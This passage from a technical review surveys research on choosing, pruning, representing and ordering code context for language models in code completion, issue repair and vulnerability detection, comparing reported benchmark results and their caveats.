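They retrieved ten chunks for each missing function call in RepoEval, the benchmark from the RepoCoder experiments. Only 15% of the chunks were positive. Another 5.6% were negative, and these affected nearly a fifth of the tasks. StarCoderBase-3B then completed the calls with different selections:

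| Chunks in the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| All ten | 47.3% |
| All except neutral | 47.0% |
| Positive only | 49.5% |
| All except negative | 50.0% |

Removing the neutral chunks, which accounted for almost 80% of the retrieved code, made practically no difference. Removing the few negative ones raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The harm therefore came from particular chunks, not from the prompt's length. But the prompts were limited to about 4,000 tokens, so length could still do harm in much longer ones.

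Computing these labels requires the correct answer, which a real system does not have. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model, CodeFilter, to predict the labels, using 43,000 examples with more than 400,000 labelled chunks. CodeFilter reads the chunks one at a time, keeps those it predicts to be positive, and stops when it predicts that the context is sufficient. This filtering shortened the retrieved text by about 80%.

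The 3B version of CodeFilter completed 50.6% of the calls correctly, slightly more than StarCoderBase-3B did with the true labels, so some of its gain probably came from additional training in code completion. In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues had CodeFilter choose the chunks and eight other, unmodified models write the code. The models' accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.1 points compared with using all ten chunks. DeepSeek-R1, which started with the highest accuracy, gained the least.

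### Chunks that help only together

Testing chunks one at a time can miss code that is useful only in combination. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's success among its members. If $D$ is the set of $K$ retrieved chunks and $v(S)$ is the benefit of putting the subset $S$ into the context, the Shapley value of chunk $i$ is

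$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the benefit chunk $i$ adds when the chunks in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those chunks come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the chunks. Huo and colleagues define the benefit as the increase in the log-likelihood of the correct code, averaged over its tokens.

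Suppose a model has to complete the line in `greeting` that handles unknown visitors, and a search returns three chunks. Chunk A is `find_user`, which shows that the user may be `None`. Chunk B is `guest_name`, which supplies the replacement name. Chunk C resizes profile pictures. If A and B are worth 1 together but nothing separately, and C never matters, the Shapley value of A is:

| Chunks already present | Probability | Added by A | Contribution |
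|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total | | | 1/2 |

B also gets 1/2 and C gets 0. A filter that tested each chunk alone would score all three at zero and might discard them all.

With ten chunks there are 1,024 possible subsets, too many to test with a language model for every training example. Huo and colleagues use a shortcut: they measure the effect $\Delta_i$ of each chunk alone and estimate the benefit of a subset as

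$$v_{\text{sur}}(S)=\sigma\Bigl(\beta\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\Bigr)-\frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. The curve flattens at both ends, so another helpful chunk adds little once the context contains several.

The shortcut fails on the example above. A and B have no effect alone, so the estimated benefit of the pair is also zero. The shortcut also ranks the chunks in the same order as testing them one by one, because the curve always rises and a chunk with a larger individual effect therefore always receives a larger Shapley value.

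A later step can detect useful combinations by having the model generate code with a limited number of actual subsets, including pairs and triples of the chunks with the highest individual scores. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that this step can still miss a useful pair if its members score too low to be considered. The step is essential to the method. When they left it out, the exact-match rate of a 1B model on missing lines fell from 61.3% to 38.5%, below the 43.1% it achieved without any retrieval.

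Huo and colleagues then trained models to predict the best subset. With StarCoderBase-7B, RepoShapley completed 58.8% of missing function calls correctly, compared with 53.6% for CodeFilter. When it completed whole functions, the code passed the tests in 41.8% of cases, compared with 37.8% for CodeFilter. For missing calls, about a quarter of the chunks RepoShapley kept were ones the retriever had ranked low.

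### Cutting lines from what an agent reads

A coding agent often opens a long file to look at a few lines. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading files and directories accounted for 76% of the tokens mini-SWE-agent used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-Pruner filters the output of an agent's read and search commands. The agent can attach a question to a command, such as "How is authentication handled?" A model with 0.6 billion parameters then scores every token of the output for relevance to the question and averages the scores for each line. The agent receives only the lines that score above a threshold. If it attaches no question, it receives the full output.

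With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Pruner cut token use by 23%. Much of the saving came from shorter sessions, which fell from an average of 51.0 rounds to 41.7. The success rate rose by 1.4 points, which is less than the run-to-run spread that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

The choice of what to cut affects how many issues an agent resolves. On a sample of 50 issues, the agent resolved 31 without pruning and 32 with SWE-Pruner. It resolved 25 to 28 with each of four other ways of shortening the output, including summaries and embedding retrieval.

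In *SWE-Pruner Pro*, the same team (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later looked for a relevance signal in the agent's own hidden states, the vectors its model computes for each token as it reads. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label lines of tool output as worth keeping or not, then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the hidden states. Given one line of each kind, the classifier would score the line worth keeping higher 83% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain much of the information needed for pruning.

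SWE-Pruner Pro uses a small network to turn these hidden states into a decision to keep or drop each line. The pruned output replaces the original in the context only after the agent has read the original in full and chosen its next action. This method requires no question from the agent and no separate scoring model, but it works only with models whose hidden states are accessible.

Another system, LaMR, tries to preserve the structure of the code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning*, point out that an import or the `except` branch of an error handler may seem irrelevant to a question but be necessary to understand the relevant lines. LaMR therefore scores relevance and structural dependence separately, and a final step restores some missing structure.

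The table shows how the three systems performed on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The token changes for MiMo and Qwen include only input tokens.

| Agent's model | Pruner | Resolved without pruning | Resolved with pruning | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 353 | 360 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LaMR | 353 | 359 | −31% |
| GLM 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 277 | 283 | −38% |
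| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 378 | 383 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LaMR | 378 | 380 | −3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner | 326 | 347 | +15% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner Pro | 326 | 345 | +7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner | 341 | 320 | −8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner Pro | 341 | 335 | −14% |

Pruning did not always save tokens, and its effect depended heavily on the agent's model. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that SWE-Pruner removed code that Claude Opus 4.6 needed, so the agent had to read files again. But Opus took fewer rounds with SWE-Pruner (26.8) than without it (30.9), so rereading may not be the full explanation.

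The savings were more consistent when the agent only had to answer questions. On SWE-QA-Pro, SWE-Pruner Pro reduced token use by 39% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 23% with MiMo-V2-Flash. The scores barely changed, rising from 7.60 to 7.84 out of ten with Qwen and falling from 7.97 to 7.86 with MiMo.

### Searching for a minimal sufficient context

All these pruners have to predict which code an agent will need. For issues with a known solution, researchers can find out by removing code and checking whether the model can still write a fix. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) defines a context as sufficient if a model can use it, together with the issue and the location of the fault, to write a change that passes the tests. A sufficient context is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient.

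Their search has two stages:

1. It tries different combinations of files and functions until the model writes a working fix. It favours code from the files that the human fix changed, code that runs during the failing tests, and code that shares names with the fix.
2. It then tries removing whole files, then functions, then blocks of statements, and makes each removal permanent only if the model can still fix the bug.

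Because the model's output varies, a context counts as sufficient only if at least half of several attempted fixes pass. A different combination might also be sufficient and smaller than the one found. The result also depends on the model, here Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a stronger model might need less context.

Jia and colleagues applied the search to 10,000 issues from SWE-Smith, a collection separate from their test set, and found a sufficient context for 3,157 of them. The original contexts for these averaged 49.6 pieces of code, of which about four were necessary. Definitions of data structures and types were necessary most often, in 39% of cases, compared with 7% for general utility functions.

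The search needs the tests and the human fix, so it cannot run on an unsolved issue. Jia and colleagues used its results to train SWEzze, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that predicts which pieces to keep. In one Matplotlib issue about image resolution on Macs, SWEzze kept a line that showed how the program calculates the display scale, and GPT-5.2 or another repair model could then fix the issue. SWE-Pruner and another compressor, LongCodeZip, removed that line, and the fixes failed.

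### Less distraction or only lower cost

Removing text reduces the tokens used per call even if the text was harmless, so token savings don't show that the text distracted the model. A higher success rate is better evidence, but pruning an agent's context also changes how much work the agent does. With SWE-Pruner Pro, MiMo-V2-Flash made an average of 112 model calls per issue instead of 95. It may have fixed more issues because it was less distracted or because it kept working for longer.

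Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by testing SWEzze in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. The model that wrote the fix always received the issue and the suspected fault location, and only the supporting code varied. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each model resolved.

| Supporting code | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
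| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| All retrieved code | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| Shortened by SWE-Pruner | 270 | 233 | 192 |
| Shortened by LongCodeZip | 284 | 238 | 199 |
| Shortened by SWEzze | 289 | 261 | 210 |

SWEzze raised success rates by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points over the full context and reduced total tokens by 52% to 71%. It only removes code, so the additional fixes cannot come from new information. Compared with having no supporting code, the three models resolved 4 to 8 more issues with the full context and 17 to 30 more with SWEzze's selection from it. The smallest gain over the full context could be due to chance, but all three models improved.

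This design separates the benefit of removing code from the lower cost, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from removing distracting code or from shortening the prompt. LongCodeZip shortened DeepSeek's context by a factor of 5.0 without any gain, while SWEzze shortened it by a factor of 6.0 and resolved 22 more issues, so a shorter prompt is not enough by itself. But LongCodeZip may also have deleted necessary code, which could have hidden a benefit from the shorter prompt. A stricter test would replace the code that SWEzze removes with neutral text of the same length. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating the effects of distraction and length because it removed neutral and harmful chunks separately, though only in short prompts.

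Compression can also introduce errors. Jia and colleagues examined 30 issues that GPT-5.2 resolved with the full context but not with a compressed one. They attributed 17 of the failures to broken code structure, 8 to poor judgements about which pieces mattered, and 5 to misleading code that remained. In one case, the task was to add a maximum length to a username field. SWE-Pruner and LongCodeZip kept little more than one function, which checked whether a field was hidden. The model copied that check into its fix, and the tests failed. The full context included the same check, but with it the model wrote a correct fix.

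## How the selected code is represented and ordered

Deleting lines is one way to shorten code. A program can also replace the code with an outline or a description, which takes far fewer tokens but may omit what the task needs.

### One class in four forms

This class could belong to the greeting program. It looks up users and remembers the ones it has found:

```python
class UserStore:
    """Finds users by ID."""

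    def __init__(self, database):
        self.database = database
        self.known = {}

    def find(self, user_id):
        """Return the user with this ID."""
        if user_id not in self.known:
            row = self.database.lookup(user_id)
            if row is None:
                return None
            self.known[user_id] = User(row)
        return self.known[user_id]
```

Signatures with docstrings keep the first line of each function and the programmer's short descriptions:

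```python
class UserStore:
    """Finds users by ID."""
    def __init__(self, database): ...
    def find(self, user_id):
        """Return the user with this ID."""
```

A class skeleton lists the data and functions of the class, much like a box in a software diagram:

```text
UserStore
  data: database, known
  functions: __init__(database), find(user_id)
```

A written summary might be:

> Finds users by ID and remembers them to avoid repeated database lookups.

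Suppose a model must work out how many times the program queries the database if someone looks up the same unknown user twice. The source shows that the answer is two, because `find` remembers only users that exist. The signatures don't show that the class remembers anything. The skeleton includes `known` but not when it changes. A reader of the summary would probably answer one. A longer summary could cover this case, but only if its writer guessed in advance that it mattered.

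The shorter forms are still useful. The signatures are enough to write a call to `find`, and the summary contains everyday words that might also appear in a bug report.

### Questions about behaviour

Sam-Bodden measured how much each form preserves, using 15 classes from the Python projects seaborn, pylint and pytest. Each class had three questions about its behaviour, based on the project's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them from a single representation of the class, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

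| Representation | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 1,124 | 27 of 45 |
| Signatures with docstrings | 212 | 6 of 45 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 of 45 |
| Summary by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 180 | 4 of 45 |

Neither the small Qwen model's summaries nor Claude's ever led to a correct answer where the source code had failed to. The two sets were equally useful, so poor writing does not explain the low score. But both models had to keep their summaries to about 180 tokens, so the result shows that short summaries lose most of a class's behaviour. Longer ones might preserve more.

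Scores also depend on where the questions come from. In an earlier pilot on other code, the questions were drawn from the source code itself, one model both answered and graded them, and the full source code scored 15 out of 15. Questions based on tests are harder, partly because some answers depend on code outside the class.

### Repairing code with an outline of the rest

Sam-Bodden's repair test used the 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose human fix changes at least two files, minus one whose fix failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always received code from the files that the human fix changed, so it did not have to search. Only the representation varied:

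| Context | Average tokens | Issues resolved | Context tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 | 93,700 |
| Edited code, with skeletons and signatures for the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 | 26,300 |
| Edited code alone | 6,876 | 25 of 70 | 19,300 |

Both shorter versions kept the edited functions in full, along with code outside functions and classes. Before running the model, Sam-Bodden checked that every version contained the exact lines each fix would need to replace.

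The comparison with whole files does not isolate the effect of representation, because the shorter versions also reveal where to make changes. They show in full mainly the code that the human fix edits, while a whole file contains the same code without marking it. In the oracle experiments by Li and colleagues, providing edit locations was enough to raise success, so this hint may explain the six additional fixes when the model was shown only the edited code. That difference was not statistically significant.

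The two shorter versions share the hint, so comparing them is fairer. Sam-Bodden preregistered the prediction that adding skeletons and signatures would lead to more fixes than deleting the rest of the file, but the prediction failed. The model resolved four issues only with the skeletons and signatures and six only without them (p = 0.75). With ten differing issues, only a split of nine to one or wider would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even identical runs differed on six issues.

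The outline may have added little because it lists names without behaviour, and few questions in the earlier test could be answered from signatures. It also covers only the files that the fix changes, and the fix may need to call a function defined elsewhere. The outline may also have caused some errors. To edit a file, the model had to quote the existing lines exactly, and the outline led it to quote text that was not in the file. Sam-Bodden had to return failed edits for correction on 24 issues with the outline and 15 without it.

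The model also had only one attempt, apart from these corrections, and could not run tests or open other files. This setup may hide the main benefit of an outline, which is to show what else is worth reading. An agent that sees `find(user_id)` in a skeleton, for example, can open the function. Sam-Bodden acknowledges that the setup makes a null result more likely and that conclusions about agents need a separate test.

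A follow-up added a short description, averaging 215 tokens, of the calls that the edited functions make. The model resolved 26 issues with the description and 23 without it. This was the only structural addition that had an effect in the predicted direction, but the outcomes differed on just five issues, too few for a statistically significant result.

Code completion may tolerate compressed code well. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) compares eight compression methods on code generation and completion, and finds that compression can give better results than the full text. On completion, showing the code as an image gave results close to those from the full text.

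### Summaries for finding files

A summary may help a model find a file even if it is useless for repairing that file. *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (Caumartin, Chen and Costa, 2026) compared several ways to represent the files in a repository. A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote a short summary of each file's role and a longer technical one. The table shows how often the top five results included at least one file that needed fixing, across the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. CodeXEmbed is an embedding model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is a language model that read the files' representations and picked the most relevant files.

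| Representation | Total tokens | BM25 | CodeXEmbed | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | 2.9 million | 28.4% | 51.6% | 66.8% |
| Short summaries | 39.7 million | 44.0% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Technical summaries | 245.0 million | 37.8% | 67.0% | – |
| Full source | 830.0 million | 67.6% | 73.2% | 72.1% |

With CodeXEmbed and Qwen, short summaries a twentieth as long as the source code did about as well as the source code itself. BM25 did much better with the source, probably because summaries leave out many of the exact names it matches on. A smaller 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with short summaries than with file paths. On a second collection of 150 bugs in Python, Java and Kotlin, CodeXEmbed found a correct file more often with short summaries (66.7%) than with the source (58.7%).

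Caumartin and colleagues also had the model invent five bug reports for each file, to match the style of real ones. Searching these gave worse results than searching file paths, for every retriever on both collections.

Short representations also help when a model has to compare many candidates. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was given up to 20 files from an earlier search and reordered them in a single prompt of at most 16,000 tokens. All 20 summaries usually fitted, but in about 85% of the SWE-bench tasks, only five files or fewer fitted as full source. For one set of candidates, reordering with summaries raised the share of tasks with a correct file in the top five from 62.6% to 78.8%, while reordering with full source lowered it slightly.

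These results cover only finding files, and Caumartin and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to more fixes. *AOCI* (2026), which proposes another kind of repository index, notes that summaries help locate code but are hard to keep up to date as the code changes.

### Summaries of examples

In the task of making slow Python programs faster, summaries led to better code than source code did. *FasterPy* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws on more than 60,000 pairs of slow and fast solutions to programming problems, each with a short summary of what made the fast one faster. Given a new program, the system finds similar slow ones and adds up to two of their summaries to the prompt.

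GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote 752 programs, and the material it was given from the retrieved examples varied. A program counts as improved if it passes its tests and runs at least 10% faster.

| Retrieved material | Passed the tests | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Code | 90.2% | 68.3% |
| Summaries | 95.6% | 76.1% |
| Summaries and code | 93.6% | 72.4% |

Summaries also did best with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but they had an advantage there because Wu and colleagues had trained that model, unlike GPT-5.1-Codex, on prompts containing summaries.

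However, the two forms probably did not contain the same information. The retrieved code seems to have been the slow version of each example, because the system's database does not store the fast versions. If so, the summaries described an improvement that the code did not show.

Even so, the result does not contradict Sam-Bodden's. An example is useful for the idea it conveys, such as "search a set instead of a list". The model can apply that idea without knowing the example's variable names, and seeing them may even do harm. Wu and colleagues found that small models copied unrelated names and structures from the examples into their answers. The prompt always included the source code of the program to be sped up. A model repairing code has to know exactly what that code does, and often has to quote it exactly.

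### Copying code and knowing what it does

Even full source may be of little use if it is in the wrong place. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, placed a short Python function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated ones, for a total of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They tried 11 evenly spaced positions and tested ten models on two abilities:

- *Lexical recall* is the ability to reproduce the function word for word.
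- *Semantic recall* is the ability to use what the function does, which they tested mainly by asking for its output on a given input.

The six larger models could copy the function almost perfectly from any position, but their accuracy at predicting its output depended on where it was. On functions from CRUXEval, an existing test of output prediction, accuracy fell by a median of 53% from a model's best position to its worst. The worst positions were usually 60% to 80% of the way through the code.

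Štorek and colleagues suspected that CRUXEval hides part of the problem, because a model that recognises a sorting function can predict a sorted list without reading every line. To check this, they deleted lines from the functions. Deleting a single line lowered the share of correct outputs by 76 percentage points when they ran the functions in Python. The models lost only about 60% of their accuracy after half of the lines were deleted, so they must often have been guessing from familiar patterns.

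Their own test, SemTrace, is hard to answer by guessing. Each function fills a list in random order using 4 to 10 arbitrary sums, such as `arr[0] = x - 43`. Without other code in the context, most of the larger models found SemTrace easier than CRUXEval, with a median accuracy of 86%. With other code, the median drop in accuracy from the function's best position to its worst was 93%. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B lost 53 percentage points with 80 other functions in the context.

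GPT-4.1 was the exception, with almost perfect scores at every position. When the sums used four-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones, its accuracy also fell by up to 31 points. Štorek and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the simpler sums. The easy sums may instead have left it enough capacity to handle a poorly placed function.

The prompts probably made the effect larger. The models were instructed to output only the answer and were even given the beginning of the reply, so they could not copy out the function and work through it line by line. Doing so might have solved much of the problem, since the models could copy the function wherever it appeared. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, Mistral did much better after copying out the relevant facts and starting afresh.

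Newer models can still do worse on tasks placed in the middle of a long context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that MiMo-v2-Flash, with 64,000 tokens of context, solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. The tasks were not specific to code, and the size of the effect varied between models.

### The order of a list of suspects

Position also matters when a model has to choose among candidates. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 501 Java bugs and 207 Python bugs. They gave models a failing test, its stack trace and a list of the functions that ran during the test, and asked for the ten most suspicious functions. GPT-4o mini ranked a faulty function first for 57.4% of the Java bugs when the faulty functions were at the top of the input list, and for 19.4% when they were at the bottom. On the Python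 bugs, the rate fell from about 33% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar decline.

The 57.4% overstates the model's skill because the faulty function was always first on that list, so always choosing the first function would have scored 100%. A random order is a fairer baseline, and it gave about 21% on the Java bugs, barely more than the worst order. The model may have treated the list as already ranked, as search results usually are.

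Rafi and colleagues nearly removed the effect of order by splitting the list of functions into groups of ten. The model ranked the first group, then updated its ranking with each new one. It put a faulty function first for 43.3% of the Java bugs with the best order and 42.1% with the worst. Splitting the list takes more requests, but it more than doubled the score for the worst order without adding any information. Sorting the functions with DepGraph, a separate tool trained to locate faults, gave 48% without any knowledge of the answer. A good retriever can therefore help both by including the right code and by putting it near the top.

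### Search results grouped by file

Most code searches return a flat list of chunks. Two functions from the same file may be far apart in that list, and the functions between them in the file are missing. In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this makes it hard to choose the right function. When agents failed to identify the function to change, they had picked another function in the correct file 44% to 58% of the time.

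RepoNav keeps the same embedding search but groups the results by file. For each of the top three files, it shows up to two functions or classes whose names match the query, a few others from the same file, and a shortlist of candidates. It also suggests that the agent run `list_symbols`, a tool that lists everything the file defines.

Chai and colleagues also gave the tool to agents that saw a flat list, to separate the tool's effect from that of the grouping. The table shows the average for seven models on 560 Python issues. An answer counts as correct only if the agent's top five include every file or function that needed changing.

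| What the agent could use | Correct files | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shell commands | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| Shell and a flat list of chunks | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| Shell, flat list and `list_symbols` | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| Shell and RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

The tool alone added 2.5 points for functions, and grouping the results added another 4.8. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-120B, RepoNav's shorter outline worked better than a detailed description of each file's contents. The agent found the right functions for 52.1% of the issues with the outline, 47.0% with the detailed description, and 32.6% when the search results showed only file names.

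Some of this gain may come from the wording of the results. The shortlist ends with a suggestion to run `list_symbols`. Removing both the shortlist and the suggestion lowered the score from 52.1% to 44.5%, and the agent's use of the tool fell from 57% of issues to 37%. The experiment does not separate the effect of losing the shortlist from that of losing the suggestion.

With GPT-OSS-120B, RepoNav also used about twice as many tokens per issue as the flat list (62,400 against 31,700) and took 25 seconds instead of 16. On questions about repositories, it scored an average of 1.8 points out of 100 higher than the flat list. Chai and colleagues did not test whether RepoNav leads to more fixes, and in the experiment by Bhola and colleagues, a large improvement in finding files led to a much smaller improvement in the number of issues resolved.

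## Callers and callees in vulnerability detection

Whether `greeting` contains a bug depends on what `find_user` returns, and many security flaws depend on other functions in the same way. A function's *callees* are the functions it calls, and its *callers* are the functions that call it. In experiments, supplying the code of callers and callees has helped some models judge whether a function is vulnerable but made others worse at it.

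### Flaws that one function does not show

*VULPO* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel. The function `npcm8xx_gpio_fw` calls a helper, `devm_kasprintf`, to create a string and uses the result without checking it. Nothing in those lines suggests that the result could be missing, but the helper relies on another function that returns a null pointer (roughly C's version of `None`) when no memory is available. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently judged `npcm8xx_gpio_fw` safe when given only that function's code. When it was also given the code of the two helpers, it found the missing check.

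Sometimes the information needed to detect a vulnerability is in the caller. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the libgit2 library that reports success but returns a null pointer when it receives an empty message. This is harmless if every caller checks for the null pointer, but one caller does not.

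In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each confirmed flaw, and asked whether each function's own code was enough to judge whether it was vulnerable. The answer was no for 99 (72%). The missing evidence was in a callee in 60% of these cases and in a caller's checks in 19%. The rest depended on type definitions, global constants or the earlier path of the data. These percentages are approximate because they rest on a model's judgements. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *ChainVul* that nearly 60% of 1,000 vulnerabilities involve code that the fix alone does not reveal.

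### Collecting the surrounding functions

A program can collect callers and callees from a call graph, the same kind of graph that structural retrieval uses. It starts at the function under analysis, $t$, and follows the calls backwards and forwards to a fixed depth. *CoSA* (2026), a system that rates the severity of vulnerabilities, defines the result roughly as

$$V=\{t\}\cup \text{uniq}\bigl(\text{callers}_{d_1}(t)\bigr)\cup \text{uniq}\bigl(\text{callees}_{d_2}(t)\bigr)$$

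Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the maximum depths, and "uniq" removes duplicates. The program can identify each function by both its name and its file, because two files may define different functions with the same name.

Systems follow calls to different depths. *Antaeus* (2026) stops at direct callees, the *VULPO* pipeline goes two steps through the call graph, and *Beyond True or False* (2026) follows callers for three steps. All three also add type definitions, and some add global variables or macros.

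The number of functions grows quickly with depth. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 187,170 direct callees for 23,904 functions, or about eight each. At that rate, three steps could reach almost 600 functions. Some functions have far more neighbours, such as one in *ChainVul* with 67 direct callers and callees, although its flaw involves only the function itself and one callee. *Antaeus* stops after one step because going deeper lengthens the prompt, dilutes the model's attention and still might not find everything.

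In the simplest set-up, the model receives an instruction, the function under analysis and the full code of its callers and callees. Other systems replace this code with summaries or a list of connections, or let an agent look up callers and callees as needed.

### Why F1 and pairwise accuracy disagree

Many tests pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. A model that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, even though it cannot distinguish any vulnerable function from its fixed version.

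*Pairwise accuracy* counts a pair as correct only if the model flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one. A model that flags everything scores 0. Tossing a coin for each function gives a lower F1 than flagging everything, about 0.5, but a higher pairwise accuracy, about 0.25.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares F1 with pairwise accuracy for seven models on six benchmarks. F1 was 0.29 to 0.59 higher than pairwise accuracy, while the best and worst models on the same benchmark differed by only 0.07 to 0.18 in pairwise accuracy.

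The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, tested two models on pairs from 879 known vulnerabilities. The models saw the function alone, or with the five callers and callees that shared the most words with it, or worked as agents that could look up callers, callees and definitions. Each cell gives F1, then pairwise accuracy, in percent:

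| Set-up | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 56.0 / 3.4 | 66.0 / 1.0 |
| With five callers and callees | 52.7 / 2.1 | 63.3 / 1.0 |
| Agent | 56.6 / 12.6 | 57.8 / 17.6 |
| Function alone, step by step | 65.1 / 3.4 | 62.2 / 15.0 |
| With five callers and callees, step by step | 66.1 / 4.9 | 62.6 / 18.7 |
| Agent, step by step | 56.9 / 16.8 | 58.1 / 19.1 |

By F1, GPT-4o did best with the function alone. By pairwise accuracy, that was its worst set-up, because it called nearly everything vulnerable.

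The extra code explains only part of the agents' higher pairwise accuracy. The agent's prompt also always asks for reasoning before an answer, and telling GPT-4o to solve the problem step by step raised its pairwise accuracy from 1.0% to 15.0% without any new code. GPT-4o mini gained nothing from that instruction when it saw only the function, so its agent's higher accuracy is better evidence that looking up code helps. Precision stayed around 50% for all the methods, which is no better than guessing on a balanced test.

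The newer *Graph Is the Verifier* shows the same reversal. GPT-5.5, given only the function, had an F1 of 0.692 but a pairwise accuracy of 0.152. VulAgentRL, a 7-billion-parameter model that queries a graph of the code, had a lower F1 (0.603) but a higher pairwise accuracy (0.378). Li and colleagues had trained VulAgentRL for this task, so its lead in pairwise accuracy is not due to context alone. A second stage of training raised its pairwise accuracy from 0.264 to 0.378 while the number of queries per function fell from 7.6 to 4.3, so better-chosen queries evidently mattered more than additional ones.

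### Full code of callers or callees

Lira and colleagues tested four inexpensive models on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Each model judged a function alone, with the code of its direct callees, or with the code of its direct callers. These are the accuracies on C, in percent:

| Model | Function alone | With callees | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6 | 51.0 | 68.8 |
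| GPT-5 Mini | 90.5 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |

Adding callees to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by almost 25 points but did not change Claude Haiku's. Adding either callers or callees roughly doubled the length of the prompt.

The columns cover different functions because the researchers could not find callers or callees for every function. Lira and colleagues therefore also compared results on the same functions, with all languages combined. Adding callees still lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 73.8% to 54.0% (p < 0.001), but its apparent loss from callers shrank to 1.4 points (70.6% to 69.2%). Adding callers significantly lowered GPT-5 Mini's score, from 87.8% to 77.0%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 95.5% with callees, but this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

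A bigger problem is that every function in the test was vulnerable. "Accuracy" here is therefore recall, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. Recall alone can be misleading. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, the full-size GPT-4.1 flagged 83% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities, but only 52% of its verdicts were correct once the fixed versions were included.

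A reviewer judged 243 of 251 of Claude Haiku's explanations fully correct about the type, location and cause of the flaw, so the model was probably not flagging functions blindly, even though it had seen only the function. A model can recognise a typical suspicious pattern, or remember a published vulnerability, without having the evidence to rule out that the code is safe. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the estimate that 72% of vulnerable functions need evidence from outside the function. Only tests that include safe functions can distinguish such recognition or recall from a judgement based on sufficient evidence.

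### Summarising and filtering the context

CPRVul, the system in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, tries to remove irrelevant code before checking a function for vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 writes a short security summary of each caller, callee and global variable, for example that a callee copies memory without checking the size. It then scores each item's relevance to the function, and the system keeps the highest-scoring items that fit. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on written explanations of why functions are vulnerable or safe, then decides whether the function is vulnerable.

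Li and colleagues removed each part of the system in turn. They also gave raw and filtered context to UniXcoder, an older and much smaller model that outputs a verdict without reasoning. All three datasets are balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

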